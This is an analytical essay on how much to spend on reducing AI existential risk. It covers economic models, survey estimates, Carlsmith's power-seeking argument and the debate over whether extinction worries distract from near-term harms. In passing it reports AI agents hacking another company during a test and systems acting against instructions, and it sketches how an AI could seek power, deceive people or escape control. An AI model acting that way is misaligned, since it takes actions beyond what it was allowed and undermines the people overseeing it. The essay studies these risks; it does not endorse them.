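In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a year's output, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large.

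In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety. A catastrophe may happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and it kills everyone if it does. Her spending, together with everyone else's, lowers the probability:

> remaining risk = risk that money cannot remove + removable risk × e^(−*a* × spending)

Here *a* measures how effective the spending is, and the exponential means that spending has diminishing returns. She should keep spending until the safety another dollar buys is worth no more than the consumption she gives up.

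Jones's baseline assumes that the risk is 1% and that spending can remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline values a life at $10 million, about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Jones varied one assumption at a time to see how much this result changed.

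| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

He also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

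These recommendations look too high by Jones's own value of life. In the baseline case, an American pays 15.8% of income for ten years, or about $134,000 at the GDP per person he uses, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000, a quarter of the cost. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in this version of the paper, from March 2025. The formula includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are included and everything else is unchanged, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. Spending then becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best level is about 8% of GDP a year.

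The correction matters most for very large budgets. Jones assumes that the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar in a year's GDP of roughly $29 trillion. But Shulman and Thornley estimate that total current spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk is below $100 million a year. If returns in such a small field follow anything like the logarithmic rule that Cotton-Barratt proposed, the first few billion dollars would achieve much more than Jones's formula implies. The correction doesn't affect Jones's starting point, which is that people who value their lives at the usual rate should be willing to pay about $100,000 each to remove a 1% risk of death. How much they should actually spend depends on how high the risk is and how much the spending can reduce it.

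### The break-even point

A simpler calculation compares the two kinds of work directly. Suppose that $1 billion spent on near-term harms would certainly save 1,000 lives. About eight billion people are alive now, so the same money spent on preventing extinction saves as many lives on average if it lowers the risk by:

> 1,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8 million

Work to prevent extinction can save more lives than an alternative, even if future people count for nothing, provided it lowers the risk by enough. The reduction needed is larger when the alternative would save more lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, a billion dollars would save 200,000 people, and the same money spent on preventing extinction would need to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000 to match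 it. Most near-term AI harms are not deaths, so comparing them with extinction in this way also requires a judgement about how many wrongful detentions or lost careers are as bad as one death.

On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first billion dollars would lower the risk by about 1 in 8 million, which by coincidence is almost exactly the break-even point. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption implies an average reduction of 1 in 400,000 for each billion dollars of their wider programme, twenty times Jones's figure. Neither number comes from an observed effect, but a reader who accepts Jones's would be indifferent between the two uses of the money, while one who accepts Shulman and Thornley's would strongly prefer to spend it on preventing catastrophes.

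An effect this small would probably be impossible to observe. A charity can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that did not, but humanity can go extinct only once, and no experiment could detect a change of 1 in 8 million in the chance of an event that has never happened. Even the direction of the effect may be in doubt. Suppose a research programme will either lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount by encouraging companies to release dangerous systems sooner. Nobody can estimate the chance that it helps precisely enough to tell whether it is 50.07%, which would put the programme above the break-even point, or 50.05%, which would put it below.

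However, the number is small partly because $1 billion is small compared with the whole task. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is 8,000 times the break-even amount, so a programme that achieved it could cost up to $8 trillion before it did worse than saving lives at $1 million each. People can also break the question into parts, testing whether a method detects deception in today's AI systems and whether companies adopt methods that work. They still have to judge how far success with these systems would carry over to a superintelligence, but each test can show that the effect is probably far above the threshold or probably close to zero. If the evidence only shows that the effect is near 1 in 8 million, it gives almost no reason to prefer either use of the money.

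### If humanity will remain in danger

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but disputes the arithmetic. Bostrom multiplied a 1-in-100-million reduction in risk by all 10¹⁶ lives that Earth could support. This calculation works only if the reduction gives humanity an extra 1-in-100-million chance of surviving all of the next ten million centuries. For humanity to have even that small a chance in total, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The apparently tiny improvement would therefore require making the world roughly 100,000 times safer and keeping it that safe.

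People today mainly affect existential risk in this century and perhaps the next few. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of reducing that risk, using a simple model from Ord. The model assumes that every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same probability *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries of human life at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

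Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore:

> *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting this century's existential risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but the people saved are also more likely to have their future cut short by a later disaster, and these two effects cancel out. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century of human life.

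Human life may also become more valuable as populations grow and live better. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 of today's centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason to call prevention astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass.

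The effect can be large enough to change a funding decision. Thorstad re-examined a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme against biological risks. In one version of the estimate, the programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Adding a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes raised that to $7,100 to $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health work. With a 1% risk, the cost barely changed.

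Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical figures, but future people still strengthen the case for prevention. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20%, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives on average. Spending $1 billion would then break even if it reduced the risk by 1 in 50 million, a smaller reduction than the 1 in 8 million needed when only present people count.

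Longtermists reply that we may be living in an unusually dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 20 centuries of human life, 200 times what it is worth if the risk stays at 20% in later centuries. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Self-sustaining colonies in space could survive a disaster on one planet, an advanced civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats and help people avoid them.

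Thorstad thinks this hypothesis lacks good support. But the point about advisers gives people who worry about superintelligence a consistent reason to hold it, since they expect a system powerful enough to destroy humanity and could expect a controllable one to protect it. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology has less reason to think the danger will ever end. Still, even a one-in-twenty chance that the hypothesis is true makes cutting this century's risk about eleven times as valuable as in Thorstad's simple model, and almost all of that value comes from the possibility that it is true.

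### Small chances of enormous benefits

Many people distrust reasoning in which an unlikely outcome outweighs everything else because it would matter so much if it happened. If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives on average. By that calculation, a donor should let identifiable people die for an outcome she will almost certainly not affect. Anyone can also defeat an objection to such a project by imagining a larger future. Philosophers call this willingness to give up near-certain benefits for minute chances of enormous ones "fanaticism", and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most pressing objections to their view.

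They reply that refusing to be fanatical also has implausible consequences. Most people would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving a million. They might then accept a slightly lower probability of saving a billion, and so on. Each trade looks reasonable, but enough of them lead to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number. To avoid that result, a person must refuse one of the trades and say that no increase in the number of lives, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of saving them. That is awkward, but many people may find it easier to accept than giving up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a tiny chance of saving far more.

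Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities may not be so small. Thornley's summary gives the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligence for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the project would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, counting only people alive today. That is much better than the near-term programme that saves 1,000 lives, but worse than bed nets. A society that funded many such projects would have a considerable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

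The objection therefore applies mainly to estimates that must count astronomical numbers of future people to justify acting on a tiny probability. It is a weak objection to a government lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Governments already require costly safety measures that will make no difference to almost all citizens, and few people call that fanatical.

### If only existing people count, or the worst off count for more

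Some philosophers hold that we should make people's lives go well but have no reason to create more people. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who are alive. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of some 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He considered this loss broadly comparable with world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should treat existential risk as very important but not overriding, and where they could do the most good would depend on the details.

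The view also changes how much caution makes sense. If advanced technology could cure diseases or slow ageing, some people now alive would die because of a delay, and on this view no gain to later generations could make up for that. Slides by Jones (2025) suggest that people might accept a 33% chance of AI killing everyone in exchange for very fast growth, if extra consumption remained quite valuable to them as they grew richer. If its value fell off faster, which Jones thinks is more realistic for people who already own a lot, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, they might accept about 25% even with the faster fall in value, since it makes no difference to a person's own survival whether cancer or AI kills her.

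This is a stronger reason to doubt long pauses than to doubt safety research. Research that makes AI safer without delaying its benefits lowers existing people's risk of dying in a catastrophe and makes them more likely to live to see the cures. Greaves and MacAskill add that a superintelligence with bad values could fill the future with miserable lives. People can see a strong reason to prevent such lives even if they see no reason to create happy ones.

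Others give extra weight to whoever is worst off. That tends to favour near-term work for people in poverty or in jail for crimes they did not commit, but extinction would kill the worst off too. Suppose a tenth of humanity is very badly off, and a benefit to one of them counts ten times as much as a benefit to anyone else. If the $1 billion for near-term harms saves 1,000 people from that tenth, work to prevent extinction does as much good if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 1.5 million. That threshold is five times as high as it is without the weighting, but the weighting alone does not determine which work should take priority. An *absolute* priority for the worst off would determine it more often, because no number of better-off people could then outweigh one person in a worse position. It would also give low priority to most of the young people who cannot find a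 first job.

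## How likely the catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

In September 2026 the figure people quoted most often was 10%. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A survey of AI researchers published the same month also had a median of 10%, although its question set no date and covered outcomes besides extinction.

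### What AI Impacts asked, and who answered

AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers about the future of AI since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 (10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

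The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round, when the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the new round the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The doubled median exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

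Researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything.

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not take part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. About 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who did not respond would have given a lower figure, which is an extreme assumption, only 4% of those invited hold that view. Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but the opinions of those who did not respond are unknown. The sample could also be too optimistic, because the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues and their staff are probably under-represented.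 Selection can matter a great deal, as at Harvard, where people who had chosen to attend an event on existential risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question.

The number also changes as people repeat it. On TVW, Aaron Scher described the researchers' 10% as the chance that AI "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. A summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortened the period from ten years to less than four. Even accurately quoted estimates can't be ranked on one scale when their time frames and conditions differ. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists a 50% estimate from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, with no date, and a 70% estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI for the next three years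 if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

The fact that many people estimate the risk at 10% doesn't make the figure more trustworthy either. When researchers asked 241 language models, the median estimate was also 10.0%, with far less spread than among human experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) warns that the models are probably repeating published surveys, and some of the people who give that figure may be repeating them too.

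### What counts as a catastrophe

A more specific question produced lower estimates. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

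The same panel had earlier given rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, according to *Introducing LEAP*, although a commenter there disputes this reading of the answers. If those odds are right, and the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under the other two, the overall chance is roughly 4% to 8%. Extinction must be less likely than that, because most catastrophes on this scale would leave survivors. However, AI Impacts would count a permanent loss of control in which few people die, which the institute would not.

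Estimates are much higher for smaller catastrophes. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a group at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and that the experts judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, so one very expensive cyberattack would qualify. The categories overlap, and the researchers warned against adding up their probabilities, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). These results support concern about large accidents and attacks, but they provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

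### Why few researchers name extinction first

In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, Portfolio reports. This result and AI Impacts' can both be right, because AI Impacts asked everybody for a probability, while the open question was about what worried each researcher most. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance, every one of them could still name misinformation as the main concern, because it is already happening or because they work on it.

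AI Impacts found the same pattern within its own sample. Half the researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, yet fewer than half were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals over the next thirty years. The share was 83% for false information, such as deepfakes. Cybernews, an online publication, got similar results when it surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, but the danger most often ranked first for the next ten years was malicious use by people, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

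Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. An open-ended question avoids that problem but mostly measures what respondents think of first.

Still, the two answers are hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, and hardly any present harm from AI could compare. A researcher who gives that answer and worries more about deepfakes may not rank problems by expected deaths, may think the danger is too distant to worry about yet, or may not quite believe her own estimate. The finding that 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more research on AI safety is more useful for setting priorities, although they were not asked what should receive less.

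### How small disagreements multiply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the usual argument into six claims, set out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on their own plans. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them, and the third is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use. The last three are that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control, and that the loss of control will be an existential catastrophe.

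Carlsmith assesses each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives every claim 80% gets a 26% chance of catastrophe. At 60% each the result is about 5%, and at 40% it is 0.4%. Two people who disagree moderately about every claim can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than sixty.

### Whether AI systems would want power

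Thorstad disputes the claims about alignment and power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, but that doesn't mean a system will seize power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument requires systems that care so little about anything else that they would disempower humanity to get what they want. Ordinary misalignment is much milder, as in a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which has an undesirable goal but isn't dangerous.

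Training can also go wrong in stranger ways. Researchers rewarded one program for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple programs, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would act like the superintelligence in Stuart Russell's example, which gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

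This answer is weak evidence, because a system can accurately describe what people want and still do something else. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in summer 2026 were built on models that could surely have explained why hacking is wrong. But they were trying to solve a problem in a test, which is very different from trying to take over the world.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically, in a simplified model, that most possible goals favour keeping options open, which includes avoiding being switched off. Thorstad denies that such theorems show AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. The goals that training produces may also have little in common with most possible goals.

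Thorstad's criticism is strongest against people who think catastrophe is the expected outcome, since their view depends on a wide range of AI systems seeking extreme power. It gives much less support to the claim that the risk is below 1%, because companies will build many powerful systems, and one that sought such power might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, who answered common objections in a dialogue he published in 2023, has also argued that people could deliberately give a system a destructive goal, which it would then pursue as its user intended.

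### Speed and control

The institute's forecasters were five times as worried about rapid progress because it would leave less time for laws and institutions to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything worse happened, which would also take time.

How fast AI will improve depends partly on how much AI systems speed up AI research. Staff at Anthropic estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers this probably too high. The paper also cites a comparison in which the model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided.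 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if each such system sped up the development of the next. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, so people inside the AI companies share this concern with some of the companies' best-known critics.

Even a very capable system would have to overcome people in the physical world. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. The ingredients, temperature and order of steps must be right, and he thinks an attempt would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Both are quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*,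 where Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls everyone's death the most likely outcome.

Xing's point is a good reason to doubt quick extinction by disease, but a weaker reason to doubt disempowerment, which might not require a virus. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times that people are already handing decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. If that continues, humanity could lose control gradually and with its own consent. The safety researcher Paul Christiano fears a faster loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

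### Claims about remoteness that no longer hold

The surveys that Oren Etzioni cited against Bostrom's warning are out of date. AI Impacts asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, before the rapid progress of the next two years. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 22% of researchers thought AGI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years and only 4% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but it would have to be very unrepresentative for most of the field still to think AGI is generations away.

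The claim that language models merely repeat what they have read and cannot contribute to research is also no longer tenable. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of AI-written mathematics. Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* headline on the reaction: "They have annihilated my field of research".

Doubts about superintelligence have held up better. About half of the Cybernews respondents believed that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 70% believed that superintelligence does. A person can consistently believe that AGI is near but that a system able to overpower humanity is not.

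### Too unreliable to inform policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, they reasoned, but there is no comparable set of civilisations that built a superintelligence. Astronomers can assess the risk of asteroid strikes, which are also rare, by calculating orbits and counting craters, but there is no accepted theory of that kind for AI.

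That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record, but nobody can have a record of forecasting human extinction. Suppose one expert gives it a 10% chance this century and another 1%. If humanity survives the century, that will barely show whose judgement was better, because the first expert had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a related complaint to Scripps News, that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

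The surveys contain evidence for this view. AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate all *occupations*. The typical date was 2098, 56 years later than for all tasks. Differences in definition may explain part of the gap, but if machines did every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why any occupation would remain unautomated for another half century. The same researchers' estimates of extinction risk may depend just as much on wording. The date for all tasks has also moved earlier in every round. Good forecasters revise in both directions, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that researchers kept underestimating progress. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, some said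 that too little is known for any estimate. Three mathematics professors at one university put the risk at 60% to 80%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a law on the difference between 5% and 10%. But their argument counts equally against confident claims that the risk is negligible, because someone who says 0.01% has no better reference class, theory or track record than someone who says 10%.

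The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that if a danger is grave enough, people should examine it even when they think it improbable. A family that smells gas checks the stove even if an explosion is unlikely, because checking takes a minute and may save the house.

Consider­ation of cost gives a similar result for AI. A hypothetical $10 million research project with a 1-in-100 chance of finding a cheap way to remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI would save 8,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, even if that risk were only 0.1%. It would be at least as cost-effective as bed nets unless the risk were below about 1 in 4,000. The weakest part of this estimate is the project's chance of success, which is invented here and would be hard to establish in practice.

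Price's principle needs some test of plausibility, because a low threshold could let in every disaster that anyone can imagine. AI passes a reasonable test because companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, many of the field's leading researchers think it could escape control, and existing systems have already acted against instructions. That is enough to justify investigation but not a ban, which would do far more harm if the danger proved imaginary. Price's argument is about when to start investigating, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is strongest against burdensome restrictions, so a person can accept much of both.

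### If the chance is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or unknown

The two break-even reductions in the probability of extinction for $1 billion of spending are 1 in 8 million and 1 in 40,000. Dividing each by the probability of extinction gives the share of the risk that the money has to remove.

| Chance of extinction | Share to remove, to match near-term work that saves 1,000 lives | Share to remove, to match bed nets that save 200,000 lives |
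|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 40 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, someone who opposes more spending on prevention has to believe that it would achieve almost nothing. If the chance is 0.1%, the case for spending depends on how else the money could be used. To match some alternatives, $1 billion would have to remove only an eight-thousandth of the danger, a modest aim for more than ten times what the world spends each year on reducing catastrophic AI risk. To match bed nets, it would have to remove a fortieth, which is much more ambitious, and a donor could reasonably prefer the nets.

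The probability matters even more for measures that delay AI. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a year's delay would remove a tenth of the extinction risk but also postpone medical advances that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that six million more people die. If the extinction risk is 10%, the delay saves 80 million lives on average and is clearly worthwhile. At 1% it saves eight million, only slightly more than are lost, and at 0.1% it saves 800,000, far fewer than are lost. The assumptions are invented, but they show why people who agree on funding safety research can still disagree completely about a pause.

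Someone who doesn't know the probability cannot treat it as zero. If 10%, 1% and 0.1% seem equally credible, the average is 3.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the highest figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the equal weights are as arbitrary as any other estimate. The objection matters little for research, because a promising project can be worth funding at all three probabilities. But it matters a great deal for a year's delay, which the average would justify but which would be a serious mistake if the true figure were 0.1%.

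## Whether concern about existential risk draws attention, money and law away from near-term harms

According to the Distraction Argument, warnings about extinction weaken efforts against wrongful arrests, fake sexual images and lost work. If so, a break-even calculation that counts only the $1 billion spent on preventing extinction leaves out the added harm to the victims of these problems. The argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it whatever the probability of catastrophe.

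### The argument and a verdict on it

The claim that concern about existential risk distracts from near-term harms predates ChatGPT. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who called worry about superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", and the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote that for people already facing bias "the threats are here". The article argues that the critics had offered no evidence, and that the worry had probably brought money to present problems. Its example is a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, which started with $13 million secured largely through the work of a sister centre on existential risk. However, one grant in a field that was already growing is weak evidence that the worry increased funding for present problems.

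The best-known version of the argument is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, in which the editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They wrote that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation, fuels a race between nations and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objected that *Nature* had dismissed the warnings of leading scientists without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. He also thought that regulators would have to deal with both kinds of risk.

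Swoboda and colleagues turned the argument into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public debate on policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders aim their legislation at future systems.

The other premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would reduce work on present harms.

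Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument that concern about existential risk distracts from near-term harms. They found almost every step weak and concluded that its claims are "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, for example, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates because they are rich and powerful, as tobacco and energy executives were before them. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might concentrate on cleaning the training data, which may do little to stop a system escaping control.

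One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the calls for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence and would welcome this conclusion. His job is a reason to check the paper's evidence, but not to ignore it, because the paper passed peer review at *Ethics and Information Technology* and most of the evidence is public.

The way the paper sets out the argument is a bigger problem. Its first premise is that all four effects occur, so refuting any one of them would defeat it, but a critic of extinction warnings needs to show only one. If the warnings led legislators to neglect victims of AI, it would hardly matter whether the warnings had also increased investment.

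Swoboda and colleagues also rely on evidence that attention to present harms has kept growing, but it could have grown more slowly than it would have without concern about extinction. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 200 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 80% to 67%. If the share had stayed at 80%, there would have been 40 more such articles. Whether stories about extinction displaced those 40 depends on what editors would otherwise have printed, which might have been articles unrelated to AI.

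### What alarming headlines do to people's concerns

An experiment can avoid this problem by showing the warnings to only some participants. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, conducted between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

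Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or none. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate dangers, and a third about its benefits. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

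The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with people who read none.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
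| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means after correcting for the number of hypotheses, since testing dozens of them will produce some apparent effects by chance. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and there is little sign that they made people less worried about immediate harm. Immediate harms remained the greater concern, with participants in every group thinking AI more capable of causing them and more likely to do so.

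The fall of 0.42 points is the one result that favours the Distraction Argument. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because a harm such as a false arrest seems minor compared with extinction. The effect disappeared in the final experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. But the reported figures for that experiment imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so they don't rule out a small fall.

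A more basic problem with ratings is that a participant can give every danger nine out of ten. Distraction is about what people neglect when they have to choose, as legislators must when they decide which bills to put first. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank risks, which is closer to such a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published conclusion on the ratings.

Reading five headlines once also cannot reproduce years of news coverage or show how an editor or a foundation responds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 research review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance programmes can make documented harms less visible.

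Hoes interpreted the result cautiously, saying in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

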